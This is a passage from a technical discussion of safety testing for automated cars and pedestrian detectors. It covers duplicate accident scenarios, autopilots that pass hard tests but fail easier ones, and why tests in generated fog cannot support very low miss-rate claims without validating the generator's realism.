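Li and colleagues are more sceptical. They put the required reliability of an automated car at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and conclude that current test methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees. One reason is that testers usually assume a car that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones, which was false for five of the eight autopilots tested. Another is that many failures can be duplicates. In one set of 330 generated scenarios, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those accidents were distinct. Li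 and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to behave consistently, so that a limited number of tests can cover many situations.

Their experiments concern driving software, not detectors on fixed images, but the first problem affects perception too. The locomotive in Munich detected small cubes and missed large ones, so a pass in dense fog does not guarantee a pass in thin fog. A tester can deal with this by testing several levels. The second problem also arises with 200 edits of one street, and a tester can deal with it by counting independent scenes.

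Part of the disagreement is about which number the tests should support. A counterfactual test set cannot support a figure of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for a whole car, because it contains no information about exposure, braking or unlisted conditions. A miss rate for one detector in one kind of fog is a much smaller claim, but the realism check still limits how low a rate the tests can support. If a comparison with 300 people in real fog can establish agreement only to within about 6 percentage points, tests in generated fog cannot support an upper limit of 0.035% on the miss rate, however many thousands of cases the detector passes. Confirming the generator's realism to that precision would take about as many real foggy encounters as testing the detector directly in real fog.

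The tester could instead check the generator where misses are common, such as with distant pedestrians in dense fog, and assume that the agreement also holds for nearby pedestrians. The safety case would then have to state that assumption, because the 0.035% figure would depend on it more than on any of the 8,560 images.
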